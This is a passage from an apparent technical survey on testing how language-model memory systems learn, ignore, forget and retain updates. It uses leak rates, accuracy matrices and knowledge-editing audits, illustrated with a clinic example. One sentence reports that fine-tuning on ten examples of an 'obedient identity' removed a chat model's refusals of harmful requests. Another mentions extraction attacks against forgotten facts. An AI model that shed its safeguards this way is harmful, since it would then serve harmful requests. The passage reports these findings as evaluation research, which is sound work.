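| Any of four models | 5.4 | 9.5 |

The memory model leaks less in every row. Without a filter, it scores 24.8%, and a model that ignored everything and guessed blindly would score about 25%, so its score is no evidence that it leaked.

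Filtering questions against both trained models' baselines makes the comparison fair because both models are tested on the same questions. But the leak rate then depends on which other models are in the comparison, so two papers that filter against different models can report different leak rates for the same system.

The filter probably also removes typical preferences more often than unusual ones. Jiang and colleagues found that leading models chose the right answer for 48.9% of preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user but only 33.0% of those that went against one, which suggests that the models often rely on general assumptions about people. A model is likely to pick preferences that match its assumptions even with an empty memory, so we can learn little about these preferences from the reported leak rates.

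At the clinic, this could hide a danger to patients. If the old painkiller dose is also the one in most textbooks, the agent may give it to patients without having learned it from the transcript. The update didn't cause that answer, so the tester should leave the probe out of the leak rate. The tester should still report it separately, because a patient would get the wrong dose.

### How firm is the one-in-three benchmark?

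To check that the result didn't depend on the random seed, Bennett and colleagues trained each model with six different seeds. The memory model's leak rate ranged from 3.7% to 6.1%, with a mean of 5.2%. The prompt model's ranged from 6.8% to 10.5%, with a mean of 8.5%. The memory model leaked less with every seed, and the difference was significant in a paired statistical test. The main results come from the seed with the widest gap, so the averages give a better estimate of the gap.

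The averages also show a weakness in the memory model that is missing from the main results. Across the six seeds, it preserved 80.9% of its baseline answers, against 85.5% for the prompt model, and it was behind in every seed. Fewer of its unwanted changes match the excluded preference (27.2%, against 58.9%), and Bennett and colleagues call this drift benign. That may be true for restaurant tips, but a clinic would not want an agent to replace one dose with another, even if the new dose isn't in the transcript. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of Accuracy and 100 − Leak, which leaves out Preserved, so a tester should report Preserved separately.

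An average of 27.2% is below the supposed chance level of 33.3%. One possible reason is the filter, which keeps only questions where neither trained model's first choice was the matching option. That option may be generally unattractive, so random drift would land on it less than a third of the time. Another possible reason is that the model has learned to avoid any option that fits an excluded preference, which would mean the excluded content still affects its answers. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. If the true chance level is below one third, a rate of 32.8% could also include some real leaks. The main result is based on only about 120 changed answers, too few to detect a small bias.

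A tester can measure the chance level instead of assuming it by running the update a second time, from the same memory and with the same instruction, after deleting the excluded preference from the conversation. Any answers in this run that match the preference are drift, because the model never received it. If the first run produces clearly more matching answers, the difference is leakage. In the clinic example, the tester would process the transcript once with the nurse's remark about the painkiller and once without it.

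### When the instruction is implied or machine-written

People rarely tell an assistant which topics to store. Bennett and colleagues wrote 30 sentences that hint at the topic without naming it or using words such as "remember" or "ignore". In one, the user says they are sharing "these things" to get better vacation suggestions. The models received no extra training to handle these hints.

Both models did worse. The memory model's Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 84.3%, and its leak rate rose from 6.1% to 12.5%. The prompt model's Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 79.6%, and its leak rate rose from 10.5% to 29.4%. The share of answers that the prompt model changed rose from 17.7% to 34.2%, and 85.8% of those changes were to the excluded preference.

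Some of these may not be failures. A user who shares several preferences to get better vacation suggestions has not asked the assistant to forget their taste in food, and "these things" could easily mean everything in the conversation. The higher leak rates therefore include both cases where the model misread the hint and cases where the hint never clearly excluded anything. An evaluator using implied instructions should first ask several people what they would expect the assistant to remember, and keep only the cases on which they agree.

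In another experiment, an unmodified Llama-3-8B read the conversation, including the hint, and wrote a one-sentence instruction for the model under test. It did not see the questions. These results are for single conversations, in per cent:

| Instruction | Memory model: Accuracy | Memory model: Leak | Prompt model: Accuracy | Prompt model: Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 94.8 | 4.6 | 94.8 | 9.6 |
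| Implied | 87.9 | 12.4 | 80.6 | 23.2 |
| Machine-written | 92.7 | 8.2 | 91.4 | 9.1 |

The written instruction helped the prompt model most, bringing its leak rate back to the level it had with explicit instructions. The memory model recovered only about half of what it had lost. Its remaining advantage, 8.2% against 9.1%, is about six of the 646 ignore probes.

These results depend on the prompt given to the model that writes the instruction. The prompt has to describe the form a good instruction takes. With a more general prompt, the writer tended to produce instructions to remember everything, and both models leaked more. Testers should therefore save each written instruction and check it before scoring any answers. Otherwise they can't tell a model that follows a bad instruction from one that ignores a good instruction.

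### Requests to forget

The benchmark's explicit instructions all name what to remember, but users often want to specify what an assistant should not keep. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 such incidents from 146 people and sorted the information into 15 categories. Some of these, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, are missing from conventional lists of sensitive data. PersonaMem-v2 contains requests to forget, but Bennett and colleagues dropped all 4,665 such entries because their benchmark doesn't cover preferences that change.

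A request to forget usually comes after the assistant has stored the information, so the update has to undo part of an earlier one. If a test only checks whether the assistant still gives the fact after the request, an assistant that never stored it would pass. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of conversations, one with the request to forget and the other with small talk in its place. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it gives the fact in the version without the request and not in the version with it. The benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 such pairs, 135 requests and 1,742 questions.

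The table shows some of the results, in per cent. "Stored" is the share of the target facts that the system could recall when nobody had asked it to forget them. "Kept the rest" covers facts that no request mentioned. "Resisted attacks" covers indirect questions, role play and other attempts to extract the target facts. Mem0, LangMem and SimpleMem are memory systems that can work with different language models.

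| System and language model | Stored | Forgot | Kept the rest | Resisted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| SimpleMem, GPT-5.6-Luna | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 18.7 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6-Luna | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 |
| Whole conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 |

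No system fully passed more than 1.5% of the requests. The standard is harsh because one wrong answer fails the whole request. A system that got each of 13 independent questions right 90% of the time would pass only about a quarter of requests. But the separate scores are also poor. Most of the systems have no way to act on the requests. A simple retrieval system, for example, stores "please forget my address" as another message alongside the address.

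Requests to forget a whole category, such as everything medical, come closest to an instruction that excludes a topic. They were among the hardest requests, and only LangMem and the models with the whole conversation in the prompt ever scored above 30% on them. Scores were much higher for replacing an old value with a new one, at least 61.9% for every system on the two stronger language models. However, the old value often remained, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it.

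The system in the last row of the table failed 81 questions about other facts, and it answered 66 of those with a blanket statement that it didn't have the information. The same statement counts as forgetting when the question is about a fact the user asked it to forget, so it is a shortcut to passing those questions. LangMem's 20.0% with GPT-5.6-Luna partly reflects poor storage. Xie and colleagues found that it had deleted facts nobody asked it to forget, but also that it had stored only about half of the target facts in the first place. A fact counts as kept only if the system knew it in the version without the request, so poor storage lowers this score too.

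An assistant's confirmation that it has forgotten something is weak evidence that it has. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a case in which Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and told the user that it would not retain the fact. Copilot later used the fact again because the chat history still contained it.

Deleting every explicit mention may not be enough either. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together gave each secret away. In a system that stores and retrieves single messages, deleting the message that stated the secret reduced correct answers from 91–95% to 57–60%. When the same language models received the surviving related messages directly, they worked out 96–99% of the secrets. The same could happen with a dose in the clinic's transcripts. If the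 nurse mentions that a box of 24 tablets lasts three days, the agent can work out that the patient takes eight a day, even if it dropped the sentence that gave the dose. Ignore probes should therefore also test whether the agent can infer the excluded content from what it kept.

Commercial assistants are harder to test because an outsider can't inspect their whole memory. In *ForgetMeNot*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using invented users with uncommon personal details that a model would be unlikely to guess. They deleted these details through the services' controls rather than by asking the assistants to forget them, but all five assistants still revealed some.

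Jarin and colleagues also found that the wording of a document can act like an instruction. When users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more. A nurse might well tell a patient to remember to take two tablets every six hours, so the clinic's test transcripts should include a sentence like that among the content to ignore, to check that the agent follows the update instruction and not the nurse's words.

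## Long streams: checking whether earlier updates survive

Most of the scores so far come from probes asked right after an update. An agent in daily use may get hundreds of updates, and each one can damage what it learned before. To measure this, the tester must repeat the same probes later, which gives a table of scores instead of just one.

### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out such a table for image classifiers that learned 20 tasks in a row. After each task they tested the classifier on all 20. In the terms used here, the entry R(i,j) is the score on update j's probes after update i. The diagonal, R(j,j), gives the score right after each update, and the entries below it measure retention. For T updates, the average accuracy and the *backward transfer* are:

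ACC = (1/T) × Σ R(T,j), summed over j = 1 to T

BWT = (1/(T−1)) × Σ [R(T,j) − R(j,j)], summed over j = 1 to T−1

A negative BWT means that the model forgot, on average, and a positive one means that later updates improved its answers about earlier ones.

Suppose the clinic's agent learns a billing rule, then the fever threshold, then a new procedure for booking appointments. The booking document also explains the billing rule again, more clearly. The scores on positive probes, in per cent, are:

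| | Billing probes | Fever probes | Booking probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 (billing) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| After update 2 (fever) | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| After update 3 (booking) | 100 | 20 | 90 |

ACC is (100 + 20 + 90)/3 = 70%, and BWT is [(100 − 40) + (20 − 80)]/2 = 0, even though the agent's accuracy on when to call the surgeon fell from 80% to 20%. An agent that scored 70% on every update, both at first and at the end, would have the same ACC and BWT.

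*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix for language models and measures stability after each stage as the average change that stage caused in earlier tasks. This helps show when the damage happened, but the average is also zero in the example, because the gain and the loss both came with update 3 and cancel out. The tester should therefore list the change in each column and report the worst one next to the average.

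Backward transfer also has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that never learns has nothing to forget. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each task its own small network, backward transfer on rotated digits was 0.00, but accuracy was 56%, compared with 86% for their method.

The entries just above the diagonal, R(j−1,j), are the scores on update j's probes immediately before that update, which provide the baseline needed for positive probes. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average these entries, minus the scores of an untrained network, to get *forward transfer*. They count a high value as a success because the model has generalised to a task it hasn't seen. With invented facts, however, a high value suggests that the questions are guessable or that the facts reached the model some other way.

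### Streams of up to 700 documents

For 700 updates, the matrix has about 245,000 entries on and below the diagonal, and each entry needs several probes. Bennett and colleagues avoided most of this work by stopping at fixed checkpoints and probing a selection of earlier documents. They grouped the results at lags of 1, 3, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. A *lag curve* plots the average score at each lag, which amounts to averaging the matrix along its diagonals.

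They ran two kinds of stream. The first had up to 700 documents, which were short lists of CounterFact facts with instructions to learn one category, to copy only the document's formatting, or to learn everything but answer "Sorry" to questions about one category. The second had 400 of the conversations about user preferences. They ran both kinds in several random orders, because a single order might happen to put the easy documents first. Few probes were about refusals, so they pooled 15 runs for each system.

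The comparison systems could not hold such long streams, and each needed an allowance:

- The prompt model kept only the most recent documents that fitted into its context window. For preferences this was about 7,400 tokens, or 40 conversations.
- The retrieval system kept everything but still put only a fixed number of documents, at most four, into the prompt for each question.
- A system that wrote its own notes either used the most recent notes that fitted a token limit or retrieved notes for each question.

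Bennett and colleagues also adjusted the memory model, MemoryLLM, for long streams, because its store has a fixed size and each update overwrites existing vectors at random. If the store held 50 times as many vectors as one update writes, each later update would destroy about 2% of what remained of an earlier one. A share of 0.98^L would survive L later updates, or 36% after 50 and 0.03% after 400. They therefore added a second store, from a system called M+, which keeps the displaced vectors and retrieves the most relevant ones for each question. The long-stream results depend on this retrieval as much as on the model's ability to follow instructions.

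On facts and refusals, the memory model did well compared with the other systems across more than 400 documents. The prompt model's scores collapsed at the lag where the document dropped out of its window. The model had never stored the document anywhere else, so this drop is not forgetting, though it can look like it. A sudden drop at one lag suggests a full window, while a gradual decline suggests overwriting or interference.

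On preferences, the memory model had the best overall score at every lag plotted, but its score, which combines accuracy with the leak rate, fell from 93.8 for the conversation just read in the short runs to 73.2 at a lag of 300 in the long ones. The lower score could mean that accuracy had fallen to 60% with leaks unchanged, or that leaks had risen to 40% with accuracy unchanged. A clinic would respond very differently to these two failures, so a lag curve needs separate lines for accuracy and leaks, as Bennett and colleagues' does.

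Some of the decline may come from conflicts between users' preferences rather than from forgetting. The conversations come from up to 200 simulated users, and the questions don't say which user is asking, so one user's preference can conflict with another's. Repeated preferences are a smaller concern. When Bennett and colleagues kept only the preferences that occurred once in a stream, the score at lag 300 was 72.6, and no score on the curve changed by more than 1.4 points.

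Grouping by lag also has drawbacks. In a stream of 700 documents, only the first 300 can reach a lag of 400, and a lag of 10 when the memory holds 20 documents isn't equivalent to a lag of 10 when it holds 600. A tester should record the step number along with the lag to check whether the memory gets worse as it fills.

### Ignoring has to last too

Asking ignore probes once is enough only if the system applies the instruction when it writes to memory and nothing excluded gets through, because then the excluded content can't come back. The prompt and retrieval systems store the whole document with its instruction and must apply the instruction again for every question. Bennett and colleagues stored the document and instruction as one item, so retrieval always returned them together. Many retrieval systems cut long documents into pieces. If the clinic's system did that, a search could return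 the piece with the old painkiller dose without the sentence that said to ignore it.

Refusals can fail in a similar way. The model also has to retain the rule "Answer 'Sorry' to questions about this topic", and if it loses the rule before it loses the content, it will start revealing the content.

Forgetting can also make a model look better at ignoring. Once a conversation has left the prompt model's window, the model can't leak anything from it, so it passes every ignore probe about that conversation unless its answers drift. High selectivity at a lag of 200 is impressive only if the model still passes the positive probes from the same document.

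### When a later update changes the right answer

A retention probe can go out of date. In this example, three of the clinic's documents give a temperature for calling the surgeon:

| Update | Temperature in the document | Instruction | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.5°C | Learn it | 38.5°C |
| 7 | 39.0°C | Ignore temperatures | 38.5°C |
| 9 | 38.0°C | Learn it | 38.0°C |

The right answer comes from the latest update whose instruction covered the question, even if a later document mentions the subject. If the tester keeps scoring against the answer from update 3, an agent that correctly answers 38.0°C after update 9 will seem to have forgotten, and one that missed the change will get full marks for retention. From update 9 onwards, the question belongs in that update's column of the matrix. The wrong answers are worth recording separately, because 38.5°C means the agent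 kept an outdated rule and 39.0°C means it leaked.

Later updates can also change the expected answers to control probes, so those answers need checking. For example, if the agent learns the current painkiller dose from a new protocol, the old ignore probe about that dose needs a new expected answer.

Bennett and colleagues relabel probes only after an instruction to copy a document's format. That instruction applies to all later answers, so the correct reply to an earlier refusal probe may change from "sorry" to {'text': 'sorry'}. They otherwise avoid the problem by using each fact only once in a stream. This simplifies scoring, but their long streams can't test whether the memory model replaces an old fact when a later document corrects it. The clinic would need the model to do that more often than it would need perfect recall of 400 documents.

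### Stored content or text still in view?

A correct answer at a lag of 5 may come from memory or from text that is still in the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) separates the two by asking the same questions under three conditions: with the whole document in the prompt, with only the last 2,048 tokens in the prompt, and with only those tokens in the prompt but the model's weights already updated on the whole document. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much the model loses when most of the text is out of view, and comparing the last two shows how much the update recovers.

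The updates were small. The model went through the document in chunks of 512 tokens and took one training step after each, changing only part of the last quarter of its layers. These are some of the results for Qwen3.8-27B, in per cent:

| Task | Whole document | Last 2,048 tokens | Last 2,048 tokens and updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted items in a text (RULER, 4,000 tokens) | 87 | 40 | 38 |
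| Questions about a longer text (BABILong, 16,000 tokens) | 67 | 23 | 23 |
| Classifying US Supreme Court cases | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| Recalling one CounterFact fact | 76 | 1 | 4 |

In the last row, "whole document" means that the fact was in the prompt. One training step on a new fact left the model about where it was without the fact. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the score was 2% both with and without the step. A convenient summary is the share of the loss that the update recovered:

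Recovered share = (updated − window) / (whole − window)

For the CounterFact facts on the larger model, this is (4 − 1)/(76 − 1), or 4%, a figure based on about three questions out of 100.

Two of Saka's false alarms came from how recovery was measured. On a long-document benchmark, the updated weights seemed to recover 5 points when tested on 60 questions, but only 1.3 points on 149. On the court cases, an early version of the scoring compared the probabilities of the option letters and showed some recovery. The model gave those letters almost no probability, so the comparison was mostly noise, and scoring the full text of each option removed the effect.

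The same kind of update did lower the model's prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 with the short window, 3.091 with 32,000 tokens in view, and 2.922 with the short window and updated weights. Saka's explanation is that the weights picked up the document's vocabulary and style but not its facts. A fall in training loss is therefore poor evidence that an update worked.

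More training did store facts, but it also had side effects. After 20 passes over each CounterFact fact, Qwen3-4B completed the original sentence every time and answered half of the reworded questions. In a session that trained it on 30 such facts one after another, it answered only 23% of the reworded questions. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, while its score on the general exam MMLU hardly changed. The model lost 24 of those 38 points because it stopped writing the marker that the scoring program requires. Under more lenient scoring, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to 72%.

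A model can answer wrongly even with the fact in its prompt, so a retention score should be compared with the model's accuracy in that condition. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) makes this comparison for invented facts written into Qwen3 models, tracking each fact through 20 to 100 later writes. Training on varied restatements instead of a bare statement cut the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4. Using varied examples in the later writes substantially raised accuracy on earlier facts, but changing an earlier fact's own training data had no clear effect on its retention. A retention score therefore depends partly on the other writes in the stream, and two methods are comparable only if they were tested on the same stream.

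### Lost or only hidden?

A model can fail a retention probe even when the knowledge is still in its weights. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

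Zheng and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone by taking copies of the model at different points, retraining each on questions about half of the original people, and testing it on the other half. Retraining could not have taught the model those answers, because facts about one invented person can't be inferred from facts about another. Accuracy still returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for copies from the end of training. They call this *spurious forgetting*, meaning that the model still had the facts but no longer applied them to the task.

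That experiment needed a lot of retraining data. In another, a chat model that had refused every harmful request in a test refused none of them after training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity. Training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that anything had survived, because ten refusals might be enough to teach the behaviour afresh, whereas a model could not relearn thousands of birthdays that way.

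Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can recover old facts without retraining on old material. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. For hometowns, A might have one set of cities and B another. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly and permanently declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of A declined slowly without first collapsing.

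Their explanation starts from the scores that a model gives to possible answers before it turns them into probabilities. For an old fact a, the change in these scores after t steps splits into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c(t) is the average change over old facts of the same type, and v_a(t) is the change specific to this fact. Suppose a model scores possible hometowns for someone from Boston, giving Boston 6, Lyon 4 and Denver 3, and all the new people come from French cities. If training adds 3 points to every French city, Lyon rises to 7 and becomes the model's answer. Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the information about this person is intact, and the model answers correctly again once the common shift shrinks enough. When Palit and colleagues subtracted c(t) from the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

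They repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, using CounterFact facts that it already knew. Recall of these facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned attributes, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers, perhaps because a product's type hints at its maker, so the common shift stays useful. In the product case, removing a single direction from each weight update still restored most of the old facts. These results come from one small model, and the two sets of new facts differ in other ways too, so the explanation for the difference is less certain than the difference itself.

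In these experiments, the collapse came before the model had learned the new facts, so an update that stops early can leave the model at its worst point. A tester could detect this by also probing the model during an update and recording the results as extra rows in the matrix.

A model that fails a retention probe may still have the knowledge, so the tester should also run further checks. The tester can offer the right answer among alternatives of the same kind, as with Boston and Denver. If the model picks it far more often than it did before the original update, some of the knowledge has survived. A stronger check is to retrain a copy of the model on similar questions about other facts and then repeat the probe, doing the same with a copy that never received the update as a control.

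Updates stored as text can also interfere with each other. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an external store moves this interference into retrieval without removing it, and recommends tracking whether records survive, how high retrieval ranks them and whether the agent uses them. If the clinic's agent forgets the billing rule, the tester can check, in order, whether the note is still in the file, whether the search found it and whether it reached the prompt.

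A hidden rule still counts as a failure, because a patient who asks about a fever gets the wrong answer whether the rule is hidden or erased. But a hidden rule may need only a few examples or a different prompt to recover, while an erased one has to be taught again. Excluded content raises the opposite concern, since an old dose that is only hidden could come back after the next update.

### Gain over an agent without memory

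The same baseline problem arises in benchmarks for agents, which test whole tasks instead of single facts, because a strong model may do well on the tenth task without having learned anything from the first nine. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) runs each sequence of tasks twice, once with an agent that keeps its memory and once with an agent that starts each task afresh. The *gain* is the difference between their scores. The tasks cover six fields, including software engineering, database queries and forecasting disease outbreaks. Each sequence has a hidden regularity, such as the layout of a codebase, that only an agent with memory can exploit. Keeping earlier tasks in the prompt worked better than dedicated memory systems.

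The benchmark also splits the gain into *stability*, the gain on the first task after the sequence switches to a new variant, and *plasticity*, the gain on later tasks within that variant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with earlier tasks in its prompt had almost no stable gain, so most of its improvement came from repeating the same variant. Stability here refers to carrying knowledge into new tasks, whereas in *From a Prompt to Repertoires* it refers to scores on old ones.

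*AgentCL*, another 2026 benchmark, focuses on the order and content of the stream, comparing ordinary task sequences with sequences designed so that later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. The ordinary sequences did little to distinguish memory designs, presumably because an agent that forgot everything could still do almost as well on them. The clinic's test stream should therefore include questions that need both an old update and a new one, such as whom to call about a fever of 38.5°C on a Sunday, when the threshold came from update 3 and the weekend rota from update 40.

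## Retests of model editing: free answers, negated questions and true-or-false questions

A retention score compares answers given later with answers given right after the update, so it means little if the positive probes were too easy. Reported success rates for knowledge-editing methods were close to 100% on such probes. In 2025, two audits retested many of the same methods with different questions and stricter scoring, and the success rates fell sharply. Both audits covered methods that change a model's weights or add trained parts to it, but neither tested agents that keep notes as text.

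### Real questions that the model had got wrong

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions drawn from Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), TriviaQA (questions from trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola".

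These answers are meant to be true, unlike those in CounterFact, so Yang and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing. This left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model. Each unedited model therefore scores zero on its questions, and any success must come from the edit.

The researchers made one edit at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model, and scored each edit with two tests. The usual test in editing research gives the model only the question and counts matching tokens under teacher forcing, which means the model is fed the correct answer token by token. Anything the model would write beyond the length of that answer is not scored. The more realistic test puts "Please answer the question" before the question, lets the model write until it stops by itself, and has GPT-4o-mini judge whether the reply is correct.

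Across six methods and three models, average success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% in the usual test to 38.9% in the realistic one. (The paper's headline figures, 96.8% and 38.5%, are for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.) The same change in scoring lowered success on ZsRE from 95.6% to 43.8% and on CounterFact from 96.5% to 55.7%, so QAEdit's new questions were not the main reason for the drop. The (size of the) drop varied widely between methods. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8b, MEMIT fell only from 99.8% to 88.2%, while GRACE fell from 100% to 0.8%.

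### What each scoring choice contributed

Yang and colleagues then changed the scoring one element at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. The table below shows the results as percentages, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that trains selected weights on the target answer.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
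| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model writes freely, up to the target's length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own. The edited models often wrote the right answer and then kept writing. When asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over. Another began with the expected "April 1st" and continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

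GRACE failed for a different reason. It applies a stored edit only when the model's internal state is close to the one it recorded, and adding a few words of instruction to the question prevented a match. Without the instruction, GRACE was right 99.2% of the time when the tester cut the answer off at the target's length.

According to the published abstract, teacher forcing is the most severe flaw because it leaks both the content and the length of the right answer. The length appears to matter more in the breakdown. With the bare question, switching from teacher forcing to free writing lowered the scores of FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and GRACE by less than 4 points each, as long as the tester still cut the answer at the target's length. Removing that cut lowered them by a further 42 to 80 points.

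Whether truncating the reply is a flaw depends on what the tester wants to know. A reply that repeats Röntgen's name is good evidence that the model learned the fact, even though it is a poor answer. The truncated score is therefore closer to a measure of learning, while the full reply shows whether the model can give a usable answer. An unedited model may also run on after a correct answer, so the tester should check how often it does this on questions it could already answer.

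Teacher forcing also gives partial credit to models that have learned none of the edits. Pohl and colleagues tested an unedited GPT-J on ZsRE, and it scored 27.8% with teacher forcing and 6.6% when writing freely. Newer papers have only partly moved away from the old scoring. *HoReN* (May 2026) lets the model write freely but still stops it at the target's length and counts matching tokens.

### A thousand edits in sequence

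Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another to the same model. The table compares the results with those of single edits on Llama-2-7b-chat, using the realistic scoring. "Unrelated" is the score on control questions from ZsRE. All figures are percentages.

| Method | One edit: new answer | One edit: unrelated | 1,000 edits: new answer | 1,000 edits: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
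| FT-M | 61.1 | 84.8 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| MEND | 33.3 | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 58.5 | 92.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 | 88.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.2 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 21.6 | 99.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

ROME and MEMIT lost the new facts and also scored almost zero on unrelated questions, which means the edits had broken the model. FT-M kept most of the new answers but did similar damage to everything else. Even ZsRE's random control questions, which miss subtler damage, can detect a collapse like this.

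To see how the damage develops, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits to Llama-3-8b, and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The success rate on the first batch started high and fell sharply, and later batches had lower success rates from the start. Backward transfer alone would understate this damage because it measures only the change from each batch's starting rate.

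These results depend heavily on how the edits are made. MEMIT did best when it received all 1,000 edits at once, and FT-M when it received them one at a time, though neither reached 30% on Llama-3-8b after all 1,000. In the first audit, MEMIT scored zero on CounterFact after 1,000 edits made one at a time to Llama-3-8b, even under teacher forcing. The second audit, discussed below, used MEMIT in batches of 100 and added each batch to the knowledge that later batches had to preserve. After 2,000 edits, its Llama-3 model still gave the new answer to 98.2% of CounterFact prompts. Some methods still fail in long sequences of edits. In *BetaEdit* (2026), several scored zero on both new facts and control questions after 5,000 edits to a small Qwen3 model, while the paper's own method still got 90.3% of the new facts right.

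Changing the training procedure improved fine-tuning even more. When researchers fine-tune a model to edit it, they usually train it on one fact until it has memorised it, then move on to the next. Yang, Tang and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, 2025) instead went through the whole set of facts several times, as in ordinary training. With 1,000 ZsRE facts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised FT-M's success from 75.3% to 99.7% when the model wrote freely. A refined version stayed near 99% after 3,000 edits and reached 99.8% with 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter model.

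That result is impressive, but it isn't evidence of retention in the sense used here, because the method can retrain the model on all the earlier facts along with each new one. This may be a sensible way to run a real system, but a tester should report it separately from methods that train on each document once. A probe at a lag of 400 is much easier if the model was trained on the document again after the latest update.

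The near-perfect scores are also for questions in their original wording. The refined method correctly answered 75.8% of reworded ZsRE questions with Llama-3. On the CounterFact test, which put irrelevant text before each question, it correctly answered 33.2% with Llama-3 and 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. Adding similar text to the training data improved the CounterFact results considerably.

The two papers also report different results for the older procedure. With 1,000 ZsRE facts trained one at a time, FT-M scored 75.3% in the later paper but 1.3% on Llama-3-8b in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. It still scored 87.9% under teacher forcing in the earlier paper's test, so the model hadn't lost the facts altogether. The later paper used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, which may be better at ending an answer. Absolute success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even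 when the dataset, method and number of edits look the same.

### Adding "not" to the edit or the question

A tester needs questions about Danielle Darrieux to which "English" is the wrong answer in order to catch a model that writes "English" whenever her name appears. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) creates such questions by adding "not". The audit covers nine editing methods, four datasets and two models, with 2,000 edits per dataset.

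They negated the edit, the question, both or neither. In the Darrieux example, the edit is either "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" or the same sentence with "is not English". The question is one of those sentences without the word "English", which the model has to complete. The table shows the percentage of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that exactly matched the target, "English" in this case, after editing with MEMIT.

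| Edit | Question | Should the target appear? | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | is | yes | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| is | is not | no | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| is not | is not | yes | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| is not | is | no | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

On CounterFact, the model gave the target 98.2% of the time when asked normally and still gave it 69.4% of the time when the question contained "not". Liu and colleagues call the difference, 28.8 points here, rectified efficacy. The other eight methods had similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits mostly rely on shortcuts and compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon.

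The suspicion is reasonable because these methods attach the new answer to the model's internal vector for the last token of the subject, "Darrieux". A language model reads from left to right, so that vector is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore has the same effect on that vector in both sentences, and any effect of "not" has to come from the rest of the network.

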